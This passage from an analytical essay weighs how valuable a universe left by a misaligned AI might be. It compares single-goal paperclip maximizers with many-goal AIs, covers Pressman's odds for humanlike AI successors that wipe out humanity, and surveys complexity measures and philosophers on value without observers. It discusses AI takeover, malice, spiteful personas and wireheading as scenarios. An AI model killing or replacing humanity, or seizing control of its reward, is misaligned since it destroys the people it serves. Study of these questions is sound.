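Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine whether the first slice of value counts for more than later ones. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people at any time, living mainly around one star. They compare it with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value grows in proportion to resources, the gamble is vastly better. Many people find this fanatical and prefer a view on which value has an upper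 limit. On such a view, a mix with an 87 per cent chance of some good galaxies is better than a single goal with a 1 per cent chance of all of them.

If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations far beyond our reach, then what happens in our part adds little to a huge total. Each extra galaxy then counts almost as much as the one before, and the mix loses its advantage. The mix keeps its advantage only if the limit applies to the difference that one civilisation makes and is low enough for that civilisation to come near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of this kind have serious problems. For example, such views can imply that one gamble is better than another that gives a better chance of reaching every level of goodness.

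Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, for people unsure which view is right, the fairest ways to compare views give more influence to those without a limit, at least when every option is better than extinction. That would put most of the weight on the first row of the table, where the number of goals makes no difference.

### When the mix includes something bad

Having more goals also makes it more likely that at least one drive produces suffering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each drive has a 1 per cent chance of aiming at something valuable, a 1 per cent chance of producing suffering, and a 98 per cent chance of doing neither.

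| What the universe contains | One goal | 200 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Something valuable, no suffering | 1% | 11.6% |
| Suffering, nothing valuable | 1% | 11.6% |
| Both | 0% | 75.0% |
| Neither | 98% | 1.8% |

The AI with one goal nearly always leaves a universe with nobody to benefit or suffer, while the AI with 200 goals leaves one with both happiness and misery three times out of four. Under either AI, happiness and misery each take up 1 per cent of the resources on average, so the two universes have the same expected value if value and disvalue grow in proportion to resources and weigh equally.

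If the first slice counts for more, the same is presumably true of suffering. With the square-root rule, the mix multiplies the average amounts of both good and bad by about nine. Anyone who thinks the chances of good outweigh the chances of bad therefore has a reason to prefer the mix, while anyone who thinks the reverse has an equally strong reason to prefer the paperclip maximizer.

The problem is worse on one of the views with an upper limit. On this view, we score all the good things in the universe up to a limit, score all the bad things separately in the same way, and combine the two scores. If a utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit for good things, then one star system's worth of bad things gets more than halfway to the limit for bad ones. A universe otherwise full of happy people would then get less than half the possible score. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude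 that on this view a mostly-great future must contain almost no bad things. An AI with 200 drives would have an 87 per cent chance of producing 100 million galaxies of bad things.

Many people also think the worst possible world would be far more bad than the best would be good, which makes the mix look even worse. The alternative is to subtract the bad things from the good ones before applying any limit. A future can then contain a good deal of suffering and still count as mostly great. Oddly, though, a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally weighty bad ones would together be no better than extinction, and adding one utopia around a single star would make the whole a mostly great future.

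The two invented chances probably rise and fall together. A drive towards a certain crystal or style of proof involves no minds, so it can't go right or wrong for them. Drives closer to human ones are more likely to involve minds, so both results are more likely. Cruelty is common in human writing, and OpenAI's researchers could bring out many kinds of malice in a model by strengthening one internal feature. Pressman says an AI might torture people instead of just killing them. He recalls Yudkowsky replying that nobody would get close enough to alignment to build an AI that feels something as human as spite. Pressman offers Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a counterexample. He gives no odds because he thinks detailed writing on the subject makes such outcomes more likely.

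### Pressman's successor species

In the same essay, Pressman makes the fullest case that an AI with varied motives could leave a valuable universe. He distinguishes seven meanings of "doom", including one in which an AI successor species wipes out humanity and colonises the universe, and another in which a paperclipper turns everything into meaningless squiggles. He considers killing humanity an atrocity either way, but thinks the difference between these two outcomes matters a great deal. If the successors started as a model trained on human culture, wanted humanlike things and kept learning, he guesses that their future would be worth 70 per cent of the one humans would have made.

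He cites evidence that different neural networks learn similar representations when they train on data about the same world, so he doubts that minds will in practice be as alien to one another as Yudkowsky once suggested. He accepts that two models could share a picture of the world and still have different goals, and that a paperclipper is possible in principle. But he thinks most human values grow out of a small set of innate rewards through learning and planning, so he expects an AI that learns in similar ways to end up with a similarly rich mix of values.

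He then takes Yudkowsky's description of a valuable future, one with conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, and estimates whether AI successors would fit it.

| Quality | Pressman's odds |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one mind, so they have others to care about | 90% |
| They care about each other, given that they want to have fun | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
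| They avoid wireheading, which means seizing control of their own reward | 80% |
| They keep learning by seeking out new problems | 90% |
| They have a subjective experience of will | 50% (not counted) |

The first six probabilities multiply to 46 per cent, which he lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. He also multiplies the chances that each quality is missing, which gives a four in ten million chance that nothing of value remains. He calls that figure a little extreme, and his own estimate for the paperclipper is below 1 per cent.

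Pressman makes the second argument for a mix, that it is less likely to waste everything. His multiplication assumes that the future is worthless only if all six qualities are absent. If value is fragile, one missing quality can be enough, and one reader calculated from Pressman's figures that the chance of a nearly worthless future would then be 54 per cent. Another reader pointed out that if there is only one mind, it has no others to care about, so the chance that caring is missing should be 100 per cent, not 1 per cent. Correcting this makes Pressman's result a hundred times larger, though still only four in a hundred thousand.

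A more damaging objection is that a paperclipper could have all six qualities. It could be conscious, consist of many cooperating minds, break out of loops, refuse to fake its paperclip count and learn constantly, and still make paperclips out of nearly all the matter it reached. Pressman's list describes what the AIs would be like, but the value of their universe depends mostly on what they would do with it. His case therefore depends on the successors using most of their resources for their own lives. People might do that, and perhaps AIs that imitated people would too, but his estimates don't cover this.

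Another reader thought 70 per cent was at least ten times too high, even for successors close to human. Beings with every human value except consciousness might remove consciousness as a waste of energy, and beings with every value except happiness might fill the universe with complex, interesting and miserable creatures.

Pressman uses the 70 per cent figure in a choice between two buttons. The first pauses AI development for a long time, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills most people and leaves the survivors unable to industrialise again. The second builds AI, with a 10 per cent chance that successors kill everyone and take over the universe. He would press the second button if the successors were like us and the first if they were a paperclipper. But on his figures, building AI is better either way. If a human future is worth 100, pausing gives an average of about 85,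 while building gives 97 with his successors, worth 70, and 90 with worthless ones. The value of the successors would change the choice only if an AI takeover were more likely than the war. At a 40 per cent chance of takeover, building would give 88 with his successors and 60 with a paperclipper.

He ends by urging people to accept the risk and develop AI soon. He thinks that present human values are unusually good and that a civilisation recovering from a war might have less benevolent ones.

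Reinforcement learning now uses a growing share of the computing power in AI training, which weakens his case. When readers raised this objection, he agreed that it should make us less confident that advanced AIs will share the representations that today's language models seem to have in common. He added that reinforcement learning is more self-reinforcing than learning from a huge body of text and more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

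### Whether varied aims need varied minds

An AI with many aims might need many minds to pursue them, and those minds might have value whatever they were working on. Pressman argues that an AI spread across a galaxy would have to split into separate thinkers, because signals take years to travel between stars. He also argues that AIs that wanted to have fun would want to have it together, which would lead to something like mutual care. A reader asked whether this assumed that games are more fun with other players.

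Minds in distant star systems might still be alike, since every system could run the same program. Another reader expected more variety, because AIs could explore many kinds of experience for enjoyment and to learn to think from many viewpoints. A critic replied that AIs could get the same benefit in other ways, and asked why they would choose this one.

A 2023 parable by Soares describes a complicated AI with no use for minds. Its drives lead it to fill galaxy after galaxy with something like puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances with nobody watching. The AI never had feelings, and it long ago had unfeeling machines take it apart, because keeping it around was not the most efficient way to make more shows.

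Pressman's readers raised the same possibility. One wrote that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would eventually get rid of it. Pressman answered that this depends on whether experience can be separated from the awareness that any intelligent system needs. He said that if it can be, and language models turn out to have no experience, he would conclude that he cared about experience less than he had thought.

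Even if he is right that intelligence brings experience with it, an AI would need most of its intelligence early on, while it was working out what to build and how, and could then leave the copying to simple machines. Minds would take up much of the universe only if some drive called for them or if the work always required thought. A drive that calls for minds is already one of the 200 chances in the first calculation, so it would be a mistake to count it again as a separate benefit of variety.

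## Whether complexity is valuable without human-like goals

The puppet shows in Soares's parable are elaborate, but nobody watches them. An AI with 200 goals might leave something even more elaborate, such as planets covered in clockwork or a proof of every theorem it could find, with no one to enjoy it. Yudkowsky would call that universe worthless. Others think an intricate universe is better than a dull one even when it is empty, and a few think the growth of complexity or intelligence matters more than anything else.

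The claim that complex things are valuable is different from the claim that human values are complex, which Yudkowsky made in "Value Is Fragile". A person's tastes could take a whole book to describe and still be only a long list of simple pleasures. Complexity also has several meanings, some of which have little to do with worth.

### Three measures of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. It is very low for a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses nearly always needs a program about a million bits long, because the tosses have no pattern that a shorter program could use. Fewer than one in 500 such records can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the record.

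Random noise therefore has the highest Kolmogorov complexity. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), concludes that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness, not organisation. An organised object usually has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than a random object of the same size, because the need to function or to make sense rules out most arrangements. Much of the complexity it does have is accidental. For example, different species often have slightly different proteins that do the same job, and a genome's Kolmogorov complexity includes all these arbitrary differences.

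Bennett prefers a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to unfold an object from a short description. An object x is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if

P<sub>t</sub>(x) / P(x) < 2<sup>−b</sup>

Here P(x) is the chance that a computer running a random string of bits as its program prints x and stops, and P<sub>t</sub>(x) is the chance that it does so within t steps. If b is 20, fewer than one in a million of the random programs that print x finish within t steps, so the object itself is evidence that it came from a long process.

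A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the fastest way to print them is to copy them from a list in the program. The second million digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can produce them by calculating pi and throwing away the first million digits. This takes much longer than copying, so the digits may be deep, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

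An old object isn't necessarily deep. A rock may contain evidence of a billion years of radioactive decay, but a computer could simulate those years quickly because so little happened in them. Bennett also considered measuring how much information the distant parts of an object share, but rejected the idea because smashing a pane of glass instantly creates matching edges, which share a lot of information. A shallow object, by contrast, is very unlikely to become deep quickly.

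The third measure is effective complexity, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) define as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. It ignores whatever is random or incidental. A string of zeros has one simple regularity and a series of coin tosses has none, so both have low effective complexity. It is highest for things between strict order and randomness.

### A crystal, a gas, a rainforest and a library

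Suppose we apply these measures to a crystal, a hot gas, a rainforest and a library of mathematical proofs. For each of the first million statements in some standard order, the library contains the shortest proof, if that proof has fewer than a thousand symbols.

| | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Low | Low | Low |
| Hot gas | Highest for its size | Low | Low |
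| Rainforest | High | High | High |
| Library of proofs | Low | Probably very high | Low |

The gas has the highest Kolmogorov complexity because a full description must give the position and speed of every molecule. The forest also contains a lot of random detail, but its high effective complexity comes from its genomes, its animals' bodies and the ways its species depend on one another. Bennett estimates that any two cells from opposite ends of a complex animal share at least about a hundred million bits of information, mostly because they carry the same genome.

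The library's row is the most surprising. A program of a few thousand bits could produce the library by trying every string of symbols as a possible proof of each statement. Because the program is so short, the library has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it probably has great depth because the program would take an astronomically long time to run. Its effective complexity is also low, since the short program captures all its regularities. If mathematicians had chosen the library's contents for interest, its effective complexity would be somewhat higher, because a description would have to include their choices.

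Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to worth, because it ranks a hot gas above a rainforest and few people would. Logical depth does best, because it ranks the forest and the library above the crystal and the gas. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, similarly compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor and thinks depth comes closer to measuring value.

But worthless things can also be very deep. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel. He thought it was probably nearly as deep as the civilisation that made it, because a pull-tab is very unlikely to exist except as the by-product of a long biological and cultural history. Asked to compare it with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said the Alhambra was deeper, but maybe not by much. The smallpox virus is deep as well. Bennett also said that bacteria that had just died were probably still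 quite deep until they decayed. By this measure, a rainforest would have lost little the morning after a poison killed everything in it.

Another problem with effective complexity is that somebody has to decide which features count as regularities. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann pointed out in the discussion after Bennett's talk that, for short descriptions, the result depends on the language used and the level of detail. This makes it harder to explain how something could have value without an observer. Schmidhuber's compression reward for curious machines depends even more on an observer, since it measures how much the observer has just learned.

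### Order combined with variety

Leibniz noticed in *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that order by itself is too easy to achieve. If someone scatters points on paper at random, there is a formula for a line that passes through all of them in the order they were drawn. A formula could likewise trace the outline of anyone's face. He concludes that any world God might have created would have followed some rule. In a passage that *Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025) quotes, he adds that when a rule is extremely complex, whatever follows it passes for random. This is close to the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

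So Leibniz needed something more than order to explain why God chose this world. He answered that it is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena", meaning that a few simple laws produce an enormous variety of things. The lecture notes *Leibniz* explain his comparison of God with an architect, who has to balance ease of construction against completeness and beauty, because the easiest building would be very plain.

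Leibniz's standard resembles logical depth because both favour a short description that unfolds into something elaborate. Suffering does not lower a world's value under either standard. Daily Philosophy's *A Philosophy Written in the Mountains* explains that Leibniz's best world is not free of suffering and injustice. But elsewhere in the *Discourse* he makes the happiness of minds God's chief aim, so he would not have considered a rich but mindless world the best one.

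In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick developed the idea of unity in diversity into a general theory of value. He proposed that a thing is valuable in itself to the degree that it is organically unified. If two things are equally unified, the one made of more diverse material has more value, and if their material is equally diverse, the more unified one does. Paintings, scientific theories, animals and ecosystems can all be valuable for this reason.

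Nozick's proposal fits the four examples better than any of the three measures does. A crystal is unified but has almost no diversity, while the molecules of a gas differ in position and speed but form no larger whole. A forest brings thousands of species into one system. The library also combines unity and diversity, because a handful of axioms connects a million statements, even though its effective complexity was as low as the crystal's. The fit is good partly because Nozick left unity and diversity to judgement instead of defining them exactly, and people may judge a thing to be unified partly because they already admire it.

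The proposal also has trouble with things that are unified for a bad purpose. A secret police force may unite thousands of informers, clerks and interrogators in one smoothly working organisation. It would be strange to think that each improvement in their cooperation made the force more valuable in itself, even if other effects outweighed the gain. A defender could reply that the force is bad overall because it destroys unity in families and friendships. But under the proposal, an equally elaborate organisation that did no harm and achieved nothing would still be valuable.

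### Moore's world that nobody sees

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the late nineteenth-century English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that nothing is good except in relation to some consciousness or feeling. He accepted that a man may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking of who will see them. But he thought that, on reflection, beauty and knowledge are worth pursuing only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence. He excluded the excellence of animals because nobody seemed to think we should perfect them for their own sake. He set aside the effects of our actions on "extra-human intelligences" because there was no scientific knowledge of them at the time.

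G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures, replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked us to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest possible world, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, and nobody will ever see them. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it rather than the ugly one if we could.

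Moore accepted that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it, and that in practice we can always pursue some greater good than beauty nobody sees. But he argued that Sidgwick's principle fails if beauty adds anything at all when no greater good is available. To test whether a thing is good in itself, he imagined it existing entirely alone and asked whether its existence would be good. He called this the method of isolation.

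One difficulty with the test is that we can't imagine the two worlds without, in a sense, looking at them, so our preference may simply reflect how pleasant one is to picture and how disgusting the other is. Moore's definition of beauty makes this worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined beauty as that which it is good to contemplate with admiration. On that definition, the unseen world is beautiful because it would be good to admire it, but nobody is there to do so.

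Even if Moore is right, his example supports the value of beauty, not of complexity. A heap of filth would contain rotting plants and billions of bacteria, so it could be deeper and have higher Kolmogorov complexity than a range of bare mountains under a starry sky.

Moore gradually abandoned the claim. Later in *Principia Ethica* he wrote that beauty on its own has at most a little value and may have none. Lamb's *The Last Man* (2018) quotes two later statements. In 1912 Moore thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he held that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience.

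This brought him close to Sidgwick, but he still thought complexity mattered. In the 1912 book, Moore said that every intrinsic good also seems to be a complex whole with many different parts, and that pleasure alone, however intense, might not be good at all. He took complexity and feeling to be necessary for goodness but not sufficient, since bad and indifferent things can have both.

His principle of organic unities, which is different from Nozick's theory, explains how complexity can matter in this way. It holds that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Suppose the experience of admiring a landscape would have a value of a by itself, and the landscape would have a value of b if nobody saw it. If someone admires the real landscape, the total is

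a + b + c

where c is the value of the combination. With invented numbers, a might be 5, b might be 0 and c might be 40. The landscape would then have no value alone but would raise the value of the experience from 5 to 45. As Shepherd reads him, Moore gave experiences of liking and disliking a similar role. They have little value by themselves but are a necessary part of wholes that have a lot.

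Sidgwick argued that pleasure must be the only ultimate good because a world without it would have no value. Moore's principle shows why this doesn't follow. Pleasure might be necessary for any value, and knowledge or love might still add a great deal once there is pleasure. Similarly, someone can think a mindless universe has no value and still prefer a rich and varied life to a simple one with equal pleasure.

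### The last man

In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley described another case without observers, which became famous in environmental ethics. The last survivor of civilisation's collapse kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley believed this would be wrong, and he used the case to argue against the principle that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man harms no other person, and he may be about to die anyway.

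Perhaps we object to the man's motive rather than the destruction itself, because he seems to destroy things for the sake of it. Routley therefore added a case with a large group of last people who know that radiation has made them sterile. They kill all the wild animals and fish and turn the land over to farms and quarries, for reasons that seem good to them, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought they would still have behaved badly, because they would leave a largely wrecked world.

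Lamb points out that Routley, in his original paper, tentatively suggested forbidding acts that would harm other people if those people were there, and did not claim that living things have value in themselves. On this view the forest matters because of what it could offer a possible visitor, even if no one ever visits. Routley thought the suggestion inadequate. It would also make the value of a world depend on which visitors we imagined, since a planet of poisonous gas would be excellent for a creature that breathed it.

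Routley's colleague Stanley Benn applied the idea to art. He thought that if humanity were doomed to die out next Christmas Day, people who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Don Mannison, another Australian philosopher, maintained that a world with nobody to value things contains no values. He asked what anyone could say to a person who did not share Routley's intuition. It would not be enough to show that most people react as Routley did, because they might all be mistaken.

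In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Richard and Val Routley reject attempts to settle the question by definition. They argue that defining "value" so that it has to refer to human beings doesn't match how people use the word and needs a defence like any other claim. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that value without observers is a contradiction in terms, but it gives us no reason to believe that such value exists.

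The last man case is also weak evidence about the value of complexity itself. He kills animals that could have gone on enjoying their lives, so someone who cares only about conscious creatures can agree that he acts wrongly. If only plants were left, the objection would depend on the value of life or of a long natural history. And if he smashed an intricate machine that had formed by chance and did nothing, many people would probably not object. If so, their objections to destroying the forest or Benn's works of art have more to do with where those things came from than with how complex they are.

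### Bostrom's empty society

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an economy could be enormously complex but contain no consciousness. He imagines many digital minds competing. Their owners can copy and edit them, so a mind that spends time on music or friendship will lose to one that doesn't, unless these pastimes make it more productive. Companies might then find it cheaper to buy separate modules for tasks such as language or arithmetic than to employ whole minds. These modules might not be conscious in any combination.

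The result could be a technologically advanced society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth, but nobody to benefit from them. Bostrom calls it "a Disneyland without children" and presents it as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. Such a society would do well by most of the standards discussed so far. It would have great logical depth and effective complexity, and its many industries would work together closely enough to meet Nozick's standard.

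Many readers find this future appalling, although some of them would agree with Moore about the beautiful world. These reactions are compatible because Moore compares a beautiful empty world with an ugly empty one, while Bostrom's phrase brings to mind a Disneyland full of children. An empty society could be better than an empty cloud of gas and still be far worse than an inhabited society. The phrase "nobody there to benefit" also presupposes that things are good only if they are good for somebody, which is the point in dispute.

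Bostrom's example weakens one reason to associate complexity with value. On Earth, the deepest things we know of are living creatures and what they have made, so a complex object is usually a sign that something has lived. Bennett's pull-tab is remarkable only because it is evidence of a civilisation. If a society could produce complex things without conscious minds, complexity would no longer be reliable evidence of what we care about.

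Some theories of consciousness would rule out such a society. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a certain way in which the parts of a system affect one another, so a system with enough of this structure would have to be conscious. But the theory is disputed, and the structure it requires is different from complexity. A conventional digital computer has very little of it, however complex its software.

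### Intelligence as the point of the universe

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes history as a series of stages in which information takes ever more powerful forms, from atoms to DNA, brains and technology. In the final stage, intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe, which he calls the universe waking up. He expects this process to bring more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love as well as more complexity.

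Kurzweil thinks evolution increases order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. He does not treat complexity as an end in itself, and he notes that a simpler design sometimes fits its purpose better. But his definition does not specify whose purpose counts, so a factory perfectly designed to fill the universe with staples would have a great deal of order. His optimism therefore depends on the claim that love and beauty will grow along with intelligence, and according to the orthogonality thesis, they need not.

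The English philosopher Nick Land goes further and welcomes the growth of intelligence whether or not it preserves anything human. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, he argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that pursues any other goal. He also claims that every final goal in nature began as a useful means to something else and then grew beyond that use. So he thinks that in the long run, intelligence will pursue its own increase.

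Land's argument from competition is weaker than it looks. An AI whose goal is to make clocks also has a reason to improve itself, because of instrumental convergence. It could put all its resources into self-improvement for a million years and start making clocks only when its rivals were no longer a threat. Until then, it would compete just as well as an AI that valued intelligence for its own sake. Even if Land were right about which minds will win, it wouldn't follow that their victory would be good.

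The effective accelerationists, a movement that began online in 2022, give a similar argument based on physics. In their founding essay, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour structures that are good at capturing useful energy and dissipating it as heat. Since intelligent civilisations are especially good at this, the two writers urged people to speed up the tendency, and they expressed no special loyalty to biological life. Many followers of the movement have more ordinary aims, such as cheap energy and less regulation, and do not want machines to replace people.

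Energy use is a poor measure even of complexity. Bennett notes that a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy (energy that can do work) than a human body, although the body is more complex. The more thoroughly a civilisation dissipated its energy, the closer its surroundings would come to a uniform warm gas, which has no depth. It is also unclear why growing civilisations need our help if the universe tends towards them anyway.

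Moore's best-known argument applies to all these views. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had linked goodness with being highly evolved. Moore replied that we can know something is highly evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "highly evolved", that question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. We can ask the same question about intelligence, complexity and the flow of energy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many philosophers now think the argument shows only that the concepts differ. Water is H<sub>2</sub>O, although it once made sense to ask whether it was. Goodness might similarly turn out to be some natural property, but the accelerationists would have to show that it is the one they propose.

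### Two comparisons that separate the views

Much of the disagreement is about whether complexity is good in itself, good only as part of a larger whole, or merely a sign that minds are present. Two comparisons distinguish these views. The first is between an intricate world that nobody will ever see and a lifeless cloud of gas. The second is between happy people in an intricate world and equally happy people in a plain one.

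| Complexity is | Intricate empty world or gas? | Intricate or plain world, with equally happy people? |
|---|---|---|
| Good in itself | The intricate world is better | The intricate world is better |
| Good as part of a larger whole | No difference | The intricate world is better |
| Only a sign of minds | No difference | No difference |

Nozick's theory belongs in the first row, Moore's later view in the second, and the view that happiness is the only good in the last. Anyone who holds a view in the second or third row would consider a misaligned AI's empty universe of clockwork no better than a universe of paperclips.

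Even those in the first row might find little more in it. If p is a pattern and the AI makes n copies, the Kolmogorov complexity K of the whole collection satisfies

K(n copies of p) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + a constant

because a program can describe the pattern once and then say how many copies to make. For 10<sup>20</sup> copies of a planet-sized machine, writing out the number takes about 67 bits. Bennett makes a similar point about bacteria. One bacterium is much more complex than none, but a bottle full of its descendants is only slightly more complex than one. If we value the complexity of the universe as a whole, an AI that repeated 200 patterns would therefore produce barely more value than it had with one example of each. If we value the complexity of each object separately and add up the results, every copy counts in full, and the AI would have been right to keep copying.
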